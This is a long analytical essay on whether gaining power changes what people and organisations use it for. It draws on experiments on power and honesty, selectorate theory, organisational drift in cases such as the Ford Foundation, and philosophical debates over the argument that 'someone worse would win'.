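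Leaders who had scored higher on a personality test for honesty behaved better at the start, but gaining power affected them about as much as it affected other leaders. The effect of power was more than twice as large in leaders whose testosterone was one standard deviation above average as in those one standard deviation below. Building on this result, Mead and colleagues (2018) proposed that power makes people with high testosterone more narcissistic, mainly by making them feel entitled to more. That would be a change in the person, but not a change in what she ultimately cares about.

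The experiment never took the extra power away, so we can't tell whether the leaders had changed or were responding to the options available to them. If they had gone back to one follower and three options and still behaved worse than at the start, that would have been much better evidence of corruption. Business students in a fifteen-round game are also rather different from officials who have spent many years in a ministry.

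The result about honesty is discouraging for anyone who hopes that good character will protect her, but an earlier study by DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) was more encouraging. It measured people's moral identity, meaning how much traits such as being fair and caring matter to a person's sense of who she is. In an experiment with 102 students, half wrote about a time when they had power and half about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool that would run out if everyone was greedy. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. Power seemed to make people act more in line with the moral identity they already had.

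The two findings may both be true, since honesty and moral identity are different traits. If the findings conflict, Bendahan's deserves more weight, because the leaders in those experiments had real power over other people's money, while DeCelles's students only remembered having power.

### What held up

Many older experiments relied on memories or imagination in this way. Bendahan and colleagues warn that remembering power isn't the same as having it, that the stakes are usually low, and that participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Some of these results have replicated poorly. One team reported that feeling powerful made people much better at golf and darts, by about 0.7 standard deviations. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* repeated the work and concluded that power may have little or no effect on such skills.

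An effect closer to corruption also shrank across experiments. *When those who know do share* reports three experiments on whether power makes people keep useful information from their group. The correlation between power and withholding was 0.24 among 127 people, 0.14 among 123 and 0.09 among 185, and the paper concludes that power does not undermine sharing. Some work in this literature is by Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who fabricated data in dozens of papers. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* advises readers to check or discard anything he co-wrote.

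The idea that has held up best is the approach-inhibition theory of Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003). According to the theory, power makes people notice rewards, feel good, think quickly and act freely, while people without power notice threats, feel worse, think more carefully and hold back. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis by Tyler Sabey and colleagues of 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants, found good support for the theory, with larger effects on approach than on inhibition. Power influenced behaviour mostly through people's feelings rather than their thoughts.

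Power can make people bolder without making them worse. In *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), an article from his university, Sabey compares power to caffeine, saying that both enhance what is already there. The research he reviewed links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. If he is right, an official who always wanted to stop a war should be more willing to say so after each promotion. But most people have some wishes that only fear keeps in check. An official who has kept her expenses honest only out of fear of the auditor may start cheating once the auditor reports to her.

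Actual rank can also make people more cautious. Wei and Jiao (2025) combined 245 samples and distinguished the power people have from the power they feel. Feeling powerful made people bolder, but having power also directly increased inhibited behaviour. This fits the silent official fairly well, since she has more to lose than a junior colleague and may feel less free.

Studies disagree more about whether power makes people less moral. Zhang and Wei (2023) analysed 132 samples and found more unethical behaviour among people with power, and less among people with status (the respect of others). But selection could produce the same pattern in any study that measured power rather than assigning it.

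Zhu, He and Sun (2024) published a Chinese-language meta-analysis of experiments on how temporary feelings of power affect helping, giving and cooperation. Across 48 papers and 14,871 people, the average effect was −0.08 standard deviations (95% interval −0.26 to 0.11), so power made no clear difference on average, but results varied widely between studies. When other people could see the good deed, power made people more generous by 0.75 standard deviations, though the size of this effect is uncertain because only 10 of the 106 results concerned visible deeds. When nobody could see the deed, the estimate was −0.37, which could be due to chance.

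Other recent experiments also find that power can make people behave better or worse. Lamprinakos and colleagues (2024) found that it can increase or reduce cheating, depending on what a person is thinking about when she gains it, because feeling powerful makes her more confident in those thoughts. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports the opposite of the effect Acton described. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* attributes antisocial tendencies to power over other people and not to control over one's own life, though a promotion usually brings both.

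Acton's "tends to" is therefore too strong as a summary of the experiments. But they support premise 2 of the argument about worthless power, which is only that gaining power can change what someone uses it for. When people were given real power and could profit from abusing it, more of them did, including people who had just voted against doing so. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether power changes a person's final values over a career.

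### Drift without power

People also change without gaining any power. Surveys of effective altruists suggest that 10 to 12% stop being involved each year, and these surveys mostly describe people who were never promoted to positions of much power. Joey Savoie's informal count of people he knew (2018) and Benjamin Todd's later estimates are of the same kind. All of them track who stayed involved, and don't compare people who gained power with people who didn't.

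These figures are useful as a baseline. At a loss of 10% a year, about 21% of a group would still be committed after fifteen years. If we found that four in five senior officials had dropped the cause they joined for, we couldn't attribute this to their seniority without knowing how many of their unpromoted peers had dropped it too. A better study would follow two groups who began with the same aims, one promoted and one narrowly passed over. If the promoted group lost 15% a year and the other lost 10%, power might account for the extra five points, although the promotion board could have picked people who were already wavering.

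### How many winners misuse power

Selection can be a reason to avoid power even for someone who doesn't expect power to change her. A commenter on Cotra's post argues that we don't know ourselves perfectly, so the versions of us that win power may be mostly the bad ones. The commenter guesses at a 10% chance of being someone who would misuse power, which seems low enough to justify seeking it. But if people who would misuse power are much more likely to win it, the chance that a winner would misuse it could be 30 to 50%.

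Take 1,000 people who seek power, of whom 100 would misuse it. If 4% of the honest ones win, that makes 36 honest winners. If the others are four times as likely to win, 16 of them succeed. So 16 of the 52 winners, or 31%, misuse their power. If they are nine times as likely to win, there are 36 of each, and the figure is 50%. In general, if a fraction b of the people seeking power would misuse it and they are k times as likely to win, the fraction of winners who misuse it is

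$$m = \frac{bk}{bk + 1 - b}$$

Whether seeking power is still a good bet depends on how much harm the misusers do. Let B be the good that an honest winner does and H the harm that a dishonest one does, both compared with nobody having the power. The bet pays on average if

$$\frac{H}{B} < \frac{1-m}{m}$$

When 31% of winners misuse power, the harm can be up to 2.25 times the good before the bet becomes bad. At 50%, it can be no greater than the good. In Young's position C, where the power working against his goals is a quarter of what would otherwise work for them, the bet would be worth taking even if misusers were thirty times as likely to win. But harm is often easier to do than good. For example, a dishonest treasurer can empty a charity's account in an afternoon, while an honest one might raise its income by a tenth each year.

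If power also corrupts one in five of the honest winners, the share who misuse it rises from 31% to about 45%. The expected harm then outweighs the expected good if a winner who misuses power does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as an honest winner does good.

Someone deciding whether to run for office should use 31% as her own risk of being a misuser only if she knows nothing that distinguishes her from the other candidates. Most people think they know a great deal that does. If her chance of being a misuser is really only 1%, and misusers are four times as likely to win, her risk after winning is about 4%.

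But her own confidence is poor evidence for that 1%, because someone who would misuse power is likely to feel as sure of herself as someone who wouldn't. Nearly all the leaders in Bendahan's study said that a responsible leader wouldn't take the selfish option. Of those who had said so and gained power, four fifths took it anyway.

Her record with power she has already held is better evidence. Suppose that 90% of honest people, but only 30% of misusers, would run a student society for a year without bending its rules for their friends. If she managed it, her chance of being a misuser falls from 10% to about 3.6%, and her risk after winning falls from 31% to 13%. The test works less well if everyone was watching. If Zhu and colleagues are right that power makes people more generous in public, she should give more weight to what she did when she thought nobody would find out.

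Giving this advice to everybody also creates a problem, because people who worry about misusing power are more likely to heed it than people who don't. If half the honest candidates withdrew and none of the others did, there would be 18 honest winners and 16 dishonest ones, so the share of winners who misuse power would rise from 31% to 47%. A person with a particular reason to distrust herself, such as a record of bending rules for her friends, should still stay out. Someone whose only reason is the general figure has a weaker case for withdrawing, since the people most likely to take her place are those who never worried about misusing power.

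## How backers, growth and succession redirect power

An organisation can end up using its power for something its founders never wanted, even if nobody in it becomes a worse person. Its leaders have to satisfy the people who keep them in office. As it grows, they need rules and staff, who have their own careers to think about. Eventually the leaders retire, and other people decide what to do with what they built.

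### Paying the people who keep you in office

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed selectorate theory, which tries to predict what rulers will do from how many people they have to please. The winning coalition is the group of supporters a ruler needs to stay in office, and the selectorate is everyone with a chance of joining it. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope, according to Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but his winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and his clan.

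A ruler can reward her supporters with public goods, such as courts and clean water, which benefit everybody, or with private goods, such as contracts and immunity from prosecution, which only they get. Her supporters compare what she gives them with what they could expect from a rival. They can't be sure that a rival would need them, so they often settle for less than the rival offers.

Lecture slides from the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023) give a simple model of this. A ruler of 100 people has 200 units of revenue and wants to bring them clean water. The water costs 50 and is worth 1 to each person, so its total value is twice its cost. She needs the support of 10 people, and a rival could pick his own 10 from the whole population.

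The rival would spend everything to win. He would supply the water and split the other 150 units among his ten supporters, 15 each. Each of the ruler's supporters has a one in ten chance of being one of those ten, so joining him is worth 2.5 on average, 1 for the water and 1.5 for the possible payment. The ruler can keep her supporters by paying them 2.5 each, 25 in total, and leaving everyone with dirty water. If she supplies the water, she needs to pay them only 1.5 each, but the water brings her total spending to 65.

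In general, if she needs W supporters, each of whom expects u from the rival, and the water costs p, staying in office costs her

$$\text{without water: } Wu \qquad\qquad \text{with water: } p + W(u-1)$$

Supplying the water is cheaper only if W is larger than p. The table also includes a ruler who needs 10 of the 12 officers in a junta, and one who needs 60 of 100 voters. Each of the junta's officers expects 16.7 from a rival, who wouldn't supply the water because it would please only twelve people who matter to him.

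| | Needs 10 of 12 | Needs 10 of 100 | Needs 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of staying in office without water | 167 | 25 | 150 |
| Cost of staying in office with water | 207 | 65 | 140 |
| Left over if she supplies it | Can't afford it | 135 | 60 |

The head of the junta has only 200 units, so she can't both supply the water and keep her post. She may want to supply it as much as she did when she took power, but her retained share is zero. The ruler who needs 60 voters will supply the water even if she cares only about staying in office, because that is the cheapest way to stay there.

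Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that civic-mindedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good policy. In this model, that is true of the junta and the democracy, but not of the ruler who needs the support of 10 people out of 100. She can easily afford the water but saves 40 units by not supplying it, so whether she supplies it depends on what she wants. Someone with good intentions who has to hold power in a small group should hope that her supporters are easy to replace, but the people she rules then depend on her intentions staying good.

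The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than it once looked. In a 2003 book, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues compared many countries and reported that coalition size predicted outcomes including growth, literacy and civil liberties, even after they adjusted for how democratic each country was. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) found a mistake in this adjustment. Large coalitions and democracy usually go together, and the book's method attributed everything the two had in common to coalition size. After Clarke and Stone corrected this, 28 of the 70 effects in the book were no longer statistically significant, and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add about 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high.

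Coalition size may still matter. The book's measure of it came partly from standard democracy scores, so the data may not be able to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy. The reasoning can also be right about a particular leader even if it predicts national statistics badly, especially if we can name the people she has to please.

### Dependence on money

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik made a similar argument about organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). An organisation needs money, materials and permits from outsiders, and it attends most to the outsiders it can least do without. They argue that a supplier has a stronger hold if the resource is important, the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and there are few other sources. In an earlier study of the University of Illinois, they found that the departments that brought in the most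 outside grant money tended to have the most power.

Suppose a housing charity spends $1 million a year from small donors on defending tenants against eviction. A foundation then offers it another $4 million a year for job training. The charity now has five times as much money, but only a fifth of it goes to defending tenants, so by the break-even formula it is no better or worse off. If reporting to the foundation costs it $100,000 of its own money, it is slightly worse off.

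Five years later, forty of its fifty employees are job trainers. A landlord on the foundation's board complains about one of the charity's lawsuits, and the director drops the case. She still cares about tenants, but she also cares about the forty people who would lose their jobs. Pfeffer and Salancik describe several ways for an organisation to make such a backer less dangerous, such as finding other backers or offering this one a seat on the charity's board. The seat would make the money safer, but it would also let the landlord's colleagues vote on the lawsuits.

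Unconstrained power attracts more of this pressure than constrained power, a distinction that a commenter on LessWrong credits to Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. A billion dollars is unconstrained power. Its owner can do almost anything with it, so many people would gain from influencing him. A Soviet engineer who watches a missile-warning system has very constrained power. One night in 1983, Stanislav Petrov, who had that job, decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. He may have affected the world more than most billionaires, but few people had any reason to flatter him before that night.

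The charity could choose constrained power by accepting only money that it must spend on tenants. The foundation would then have much less to bargain with. But the charity would also find it harder to respond if tenants turned out to need something other than lawyers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often writes about how institutions go wrong, thinks that seeking power nearly always makes it harder to use that power as one intended. In a discussion about effective altruists' efforts to gain money and influence, he argued that seeking power changes a person's habits, colleagues and sense of what is normal. She will also notice that using her power often conflicts with protecting it. And if a group becomes more powerful, most of the new power tends to go to the members who wanted it most.

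Another participant thought most of this was avoidable. In their view, seeking power can attract hangers-on and distract people from working out how to solve the problem, but mainly when they seek it badly or their community does little else. Mowshowitz thinks people can reduce the damage but not avoid it, and that a group can lose its values long before it devotes itself entirely to power. He still recommends deep scepticism about seeking money and power rather than a ban, because both are so useful.

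Neither gives any data, and the housing charity's case partly supports both. The charity could have avoided all its trouble by refusing the grant, but then it would still have only $1 million a year.

### What large organisations need

The sociologist Robert Michels thought that growth alone would turn any democratic organisation into an oligarchy, in which a few people rule. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied Europe's socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, because they believed in equality and so should have been the least likely to become oligarchies. A party with hundreds of thousands of members can't decide everything in meetings, so it hires full-time officials, who learn how to edit the party newspaper, manage the money and run a congress. The members have their own jobs and are mostly grateful, so they keep re-electing the officials.

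Many of these officials had once been workers, and losing their posts could mean going back to the factory. They also had a large organisation to protect. A bold strike might give the government an excuse to close down the party, with its newspapers and funds, so they became cautious. According to Michels, the party's purpose had changed from revolution to its own survival.

In August 1914, the Social Democrats in the German parliament voted to fund a war, after years of promising to oppose one. They probably did so partly because they feared what the government would do to the party, but many also believed they were defending Germany against Russia.

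Robert Merton's *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) describes a similar change in how people treat rules. A large organisation needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to do this and promotes those who do. Staff then come to treat following the rules as the aim, which Merton called the displacement of goals. His example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with Admiral Byrd. When Balchen applied for American citizenship, officials ruled that he hadn't lived in the United States for five continuous years. He had been away on Byrd's expedition, which took him on a ship flying the American flag to a part of Antarctica that Americans claimed.

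Mill's miser has to fall in love with money before it becomes an end for him, but a clerk can enforce the residence rule without loving it. She may think Balchen deserves to be a citizen and still refuse him, because she could get into trouble for making an exception but not for following the rule.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes an agency that gave up part of its purpose to protect the rest. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and improve life in a poor region. Private power companies fiercely opposed it, so it needed local allies. It handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, whose advisers worked closely with the American Farm Bureau, which mostly represented better-off farmers.

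Selznick observed that the programme then did little for tenant farmers and black farmers. The Authority also sided with the colleges against other federal agencies that were trying to help the rural poor. The colleges' allies inside the Authority opposed a plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned, and the Authority gave it up.

Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation takes outsiders into its leadership, or lets them shape its policy, to head off threats to its stability or survival. People often use the word for cases in which the outsiders lose their independence. In the case he studied, the outsiders also influenced the organisation, since the colleges gained control of a federal farm programme. The arrangement may still have been worthwhile for the Authority, because it kept its dams and its electricity business. We can't tell whether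 it could have kept them without giving the colleges that control.

Within a company, a manager's most important backer is usually his boss. Managers at several large American companies told Robert Jackall, who interviewed them for *Moral Mazes* (1988), that people got ahead by pleasing the person above them and avoiding blame. Some described managers who made a plant look profitable by putting off maintenance and were promoted before anything broke, leaving the next manager to take the blame. Shareholders want working factories, and the executives who decide promotions presumably do too, but an executive who sees only this year's figures will promote the manager who skipped the repairs. This can happen without anyone being unusually dishonest, though interviews at a few firms can't show how common it is.

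### What the heirs keep

If each generation of leaders keeps 80% of the mission it inherits, about 51% of the founder's mission is left after three handovers, 33% after five, and 11% after ten. This happens even though every leader keeps most of what they inherit.

Growth can make up for this. If power grows by 25% between handovers, the total that serves the founder's purpose stays the same, and an endowment growing by 5% a year grows that much in under five years. So a foundation could do more for its founder's cause in each generation while giving it a shrinking share. That assumes the rest of the money does no harm by the founder's standards. If all of it works against him instead, a foundation that keeps a fraction s of the mission has a net share of 2s − 1. This is 60% after one handover, then 28%, 2% and −18% after the next three.

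The losses compound only because each generation copies the one before it. If every new board went back to the founder's instructions and followed 80% of them, the board in place after ten handovers would still be following 80%. Going back to the instructions works only if the founder left ones clear enough to follow.

The Ford Foundation is the best-known case of a founding family losing control, though its founders left it very little guidance to follow. Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set it up in 1936 with $25,000 for "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". Ford and Walker, Edsel's grandson and the foundation's then president, recount its history in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended*. After Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, Edsel's son Henry Ford II passed on their bequests, which made it the largest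 foundation in the world. This arrangement also served the family well. It spared them a huge inheritance tax and left them in control of the car company, because the foundation's shares carried no votes.

Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board on 11 December 1976. In his resignation letter, quoted by the conservative Capital Research Center, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that it was hard to see any recognition of this. He had several other grievances, but the press mostly reported that one, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*.

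People still disagree about what his resignation proved. According to Philanthropy Daily's *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (2018), it showed how far the foundation had drifted from his goals and his grandfather's. Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, had argued that nobody can depart from intentions a donor never stated. Ford had appointed the committee that wrote the Gaither Report, the foundation's mission statement, and had played a dominant part in choosing the foundation's senior officers. In 1973 he still thought the report was good. He blamed himself for giving up control, and said, "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board".

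Fleishman is right that the trustees broke no promise to the Fords. "The public welfare" covers almost any charitable work, so we can't calculate a retained share from the charter. But this won't reassure anyone who is about to start a foundation. Ford helped write his foundation's mission and pick its leaders, and he sat on its board for decades, but he still came to feel that he had lost it. He didn't think he had lost everything, since he kept praising its achievements after he left.

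Stars and Stripes (1977) reported that the board, which included Ford, had also considered closing the foundation. Instead it decided to cut the budget and staff nearly in half over four years, to $100 million a year in grants and 370 people. The officers then fought over the smaller budget by writing papers. One officer, Sanford Jaffe, said that everybody thought his own work was at least as important as the next person's. They presumably meant it, which made it harder for any of them to recommend closing his own programme.

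No Ford sat on the foundation's board again until Henry Ford III joined in 2019. By then the family and the foundation had worked together to help Detroit out of its bankruptcy, and the foundation has put nearly $380 million into the city and its surroundings over the past decade or so. Ford and Walker have an obvious interest in presenting this as a reconciliation, but the spending suggests that a foundation can move back towards its founding family.

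### Building only what one can defend

Habryka (2026), in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, advises founders whose plans involve concentrating a lot of power, especially for a good cause, to first work out whether they can protect that power from corruption and from enemies. He tells the story of a wise king whose neighbours' subjects all want to join his kingdom. Every newcomer makes it safer from invasion but no safer from its own nobles, one of whom poisons the king and takes over everything he had united.

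A commenter compares the problem to geometry. As a kingdom expands, threats from inside grow with its area, which increases faster than the border its army defends. A kingdom that becomes ten times as wide and ten times as long has ten times as much border but a hundred times as much land where somebody could be plotting.

Habryka is particularly worried about founders who expect their followers to stay on the right path because they are good people, and about billionaires who plan to hire staff to give their money away according to their goals. He thinks it may be better to leave a cause to many small groups that don't achieve much, because they won't all fail together.

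Suppose ten small groups each have 1 unit of power, and merging would give them 15 units in total instead of 10. Any group, whatever its size, has a 10% chance of falling into the wrong hands, in which case its power works against the cause. On average, the merged group contributes a net 12 units to the cause, compared with 8 from the ten separate groups. But the merged group has a 10% chance of doing more harm than good, while the chance that most of the separate groups are captured is about 1 in 7,000, if their risks are independent. Merging also loses its average advantage if it raises the risk of capture above about 23%, which could easily happen because a more powerful group is a more attractive target.

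Habryka's example of someone who got this right is George Washington, who gave up the presidency after two terms. Washington lost power, but he strengthened a system that could defend his principles for much longer than he could. Habryka says George III called him the greatest man in the world on hearing the news. A commenter points out that in the more common version, the king was talking about Washington's plan to go home after winning the war, before he was president.

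Washington's example of stepping down after two terms held for more than 140 years, until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940. The two-term limit became law in 1951. Washington had the unusual advantage of being able to hand his power to an elected successor whom Congress and the courts could restrain. If the director of a small charity walks out, whoever is nearest may take over.

Another commenter objects that coordinated groups are usually harder to co-opt. The conquistadors exploited conflicts among the peoples of the Americas, and the Persian Empire paid Greeks to fight each other. Habryka largely accepts this. He thinks the worst arrangement is a loose movement that follows whichever thinker currently has the most prestige, because it attracts plenty of money and people but can do little to keep them working toward its purpose. He would worry less about his own community, which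 includes much of the AI safety movement, if it had formal membership and something like courts.

The objection and the king's story involve different dangers. The conquistadors came from outside and needed local allies, so a more united population would have been harder to conquer. The noble with the poison was already inside the kingdom, so unity gave no protection against him and increased what he could take.

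Some readers took the essay as a general warning against power, so the next day Habryka published *Let goodness conquer all that it can defend* (2026). He rejects innocence as a moral ideal and says he is glad about the colonisation of North America, despite the atrocities, because of the democracy that resulted. Many commenters were appalled, and one asked whether any level of atrocity would have changed his mind. Others pointed out that a good result doesn't show that the atrocities were necessary. Under his rule, a founder would ask whether she can keep what she takes, but she would need another rule to decide whether she is justified in taking it.

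### Safeguards and what they cost

Term limits stop a leader from using her office to stay in it indefinitely. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that economies grow faster where leaders change more often, in autocracies as well as democracies. This is only a correlation, though, and term limits remove every leader, not just the bad ones voters would reject. A leader who can't run again also loses her reason to please voters. Ferraz and Finan's *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011) used audits of Brazilian towns and found that mayors who could run again misappropriated about 27% less money than mayors who couldn't.

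Term limits also mean more handovers. If an organisation loses a fifth of its remaining mission at each handover and its leaders serve for twelve years, it has two handovers in 36 years and keeps 64% of the mission. With a four-year limit, it has eight handovers and keeps 17%. Term limits therefore suit organisations whose greatest danger is a leader who won't leave, and whose purpose is written down clearly enough for a newcomer to follow.

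A founder can avoid most handovers by making the organisation spend all its money and close. The industrialist John M. Olin chose this after Henry Ford II resigned. Fleishman quotes James Piereson, who later ran Olin's foundation, as saying Olin concluded that people who didn't share his principles would probably take it over after his death. Olin told his trustees to spend everything within their working lifetimes, and the foundation closed in 2005. People usually consider it faithful to his aims, but since people he had chosen ran it, we can't tell what their successors would have done.

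A foundation that spends all its money and closes gives up a lot of power. A fund of $100 million that earns 5% a year after inflation can spend $5 million a year forever, or about $7.1 million a year for 25 years. Spending it down puts an extra $52 million into the founder's cause during those 25 years and nothing afterwards. If the fund were permanent, the next generation of trustees would spend $125 million over their own 25 years. If they spent 80% of that on the founder's mission, the cause would receive $100 million.

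If we value a dollar spent later the same as a dollar spent now, and treat redirected money as harmless, spending down is better only if each generation keeps less than about 30%. It looks much better if the problem is urgent, or if the founder thinks, as Olin did, that his money might help his opponents. Fleishman worries that if many donors reason this way and stop endowing permanent foundations, America may lose an important source of money for new civic organisations.

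Dividing authority can work too. Lipset, Trow and Coleman's *Union Democracy* (1956) describes the American printers' union as an exception to Michels's rule, because two permanent parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. But printers were unusual in that they earned nearly as much as their union's officials, so a defeated official could go back to his trade without losing much. They also spent much of their free time together, so the leaders didn't control everything that members heard.

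Divided authority makes it harder to do good things as well as bad ones. Suppose a charity's board has a 20% chance of falling under the control of someone who would misuse it, and also rejects 20% of good plans by mistake. If the charity adds an independent members' council with the same faults, and every plan needs the approval of both, the chance that both fall under such control is only 4%. But the share of good plans approved also falls, from 80% to 64%. A commenter on Habryka's essay adds that a durable institution preserves its founders' mistakes, and a charity that has to persuade two bodies will be slower to correct them.

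The council also has to be independent. If the same foundation pays for both bodies, whoever controls one will probably control the other, and the charity will have given up a fifth of its good plans for very little protection.

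## The reply that someone worse would win

An organisation that limits its own power makes it easier for a less careful rival to beat it. People who have traded some of their values for power often point this out in their own defence, as do AI companies. They argue that somebody was always going to run the ministry or win the market, so we should compare them with whoever would have done it instead, rather than with a morally perfect person.

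The value of winning also depends on who would otherwise have won. Suppose a person wins power P with a retained share S, and her rival's share, measured by her values, would have been R. Her victory is then worth P × (S − R), minus any harm she does on the way and any good she could have done elsewhere. If P is 10, an official who keeps only a tenth of her purpose but shuts out a rival with a share of −0.2 has gained 3 units. If she keeps none of it, she has still gained 2. Power she can't use for anything she cares about may therefore be worth having if it keeps out someone worse. This doesn't refute the premise that power serving none of her values is worthless, since keeping the rival out does serve them, but it can excuse a great deal of compromise.

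### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case is from the philosopher Bernard Williams's "A Critique of Utilitarianism". George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. When George says he opposes chemical warfare, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

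A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce, will tell George to take the job. Williams objects that this leaves out the special responsibility people have for their own actions but not for anyone else's. He connects that responsibility with integrity, roughly meaning that a person's actions come from his commitments. If George takes the job because of what the keener man would do with it, the keener man's plans determine what George does with his life. Anyone ready to do something terrible could redirect him in the same way.

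How much this matters to George depends on what he values. If he wants as few chemical weapons as possible to exist, taking the job might serve his values. If he also wants not to make them himself, as Gandhi might want above all not to be a killer, the job can't serve that wish, whoever the other candidate is.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the same excuse in a 1975 essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He thinks consequences should decide the matter, but that people who say "if I don't do it, someone else will" usually count too few of them. A scientist who turns down a weapons job might find more useful research. His refusal might make such work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can without being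 fired, he will deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

Williams distrusts such arguments. He says that some of these side effects are so implausible that nobody would believe in them if they weren't needed to reach the respectable answer. But Glover doesn't claim that side effects always settle the question. If the scientist has a large family, no other prospects and no influence on anyone, they may not be enough to justify refusing the job, and then Glover thinks a strict consequentialist should take it. Refusing would keep the scientist's hands clean while other people suffer for it. Glover compares such a refusal to what the old woman does in *The Brothers Karamazov* when an angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion. She kicks away the sinners who cling to her, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

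Glover also thinks we confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire a man who can't bring himself to make weapons and still think he chose wrongly.

George's case has a more practical weakness for someone weighing power against values. To keep the job, George has to be nearly as useful as the keen chemist he is keeping out. If that chemist would make 10 units of progress a year and the laboratory would fire anyone who made fewer than 8, George can prevent only 2 units a year and must produce the other 8 himself. After a few years, he may also come to take pride in some of that work.

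### Responsibility and dirty hands

The sociologist Max Weber gave the most serious form of this defence in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich in January 1919, during a revolution that many of them supported. Weber contrasts an ethic of ultimate ends, in which a person does what is right and leaves the results to God, with an ethic of responsibility, in which he answers for the foreseeable results of his actions and has to allow for other people's ordinary flaws. Weber says that a politician must resist evil by force, contrary to the Sermon on the Mount, because otherwise "you are responsible for the evil winning out".

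On this view, a candidate who loses honourably to a tyrant can't say that the tyranny is somebody else's doing. But Weber gives people who compromise much less support than they tend to remember. He says no ethics can tell us when a good end justifies a dangerous means. He mentions socialists who would have chosen several more years of war followed by revolution over immediate peace without one. He thought any trained socialist knew that the revolution could produce only another bourgeois economy, without the feudal remnants. He also recalls officers who told their men before every offensive that this one would be the last.

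Weber also gives a reason to doubt that the better contender will stay better. A leader who wants to establish justice by force needs a following, and he has to keep rewarding it with revenge, power and spoils. What he achieves then depends more on his followers' motives than on his own. Weber asks how the rule of the workers' and soldiers' councils differs from that of the old regime, apart from who holds power and how amateurish they are. If both sides need the same kind of following to win, S and R may end up close together, however far apart the two leaders started.

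Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, describes a decent candidate who can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, who wants the contracts for building schools over the next four years. Walzer thinks that politicians have to hustle and lie because others are willing to, and those others set the terms of the competition. He argues that the candidate should make the deal if the election matters enough. But the deal is still wrong, so the candidate should believe himself guilty afterwards, and Walzer takes that guilt as evidence that he is the kind of man we wanted.

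Guilt is rather weak evidence, though. A man can feel terrible about every deal he makes and keep making them, and his retained share will fall as fast as if he felt no guilt. The lack of guilt may be more informative. If the candidate felt sick about the first contract but signs the fourth casually, his values may have changed.

Walzer also argues that someone who chooses to run has promised his supporters to try to win, so he can't refuse every unpleasant means of doing so. But Walzer thinks people who haven't yet run probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. The argument that someone worse would win is therefore stronger for a candidate in the last week of a campaign than for someone deciding whether to run.

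### Whether good values can compete

If everybody has to match the least scrupulous competitor, good values might lose in the long run no matter who holds them. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known statement of this fear. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all the farms wipes out the profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. They soon switch theirs off too, and eventually nobody earns anything.

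In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people often treat two different problems as one. In the first, which the fish farms illustrate, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, so everyone would welcome an agreement that held. The second, harder problem arises when some competitors' values give them an advantage. Those competitors like the outcome, so they have no reason to agree to anything else.

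Nick Bostrom described a version of the harder problem in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined that people could copy minds as software and hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs. Art, play, friendship and perhaps consciousness take time and resources, so minds that gave them up could work more and make more copies of themselves, until there was a rich and busy civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy it. He thought that preventing this might take a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

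The usual reason for optimism is what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, people with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for their rivals. Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian competing against an agent that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in exactly the same way until the end, when the utilitarian spends his on happiness instead of paperclips. If utilitarians start with 60% of the world's resources, they should finish with about 60%.

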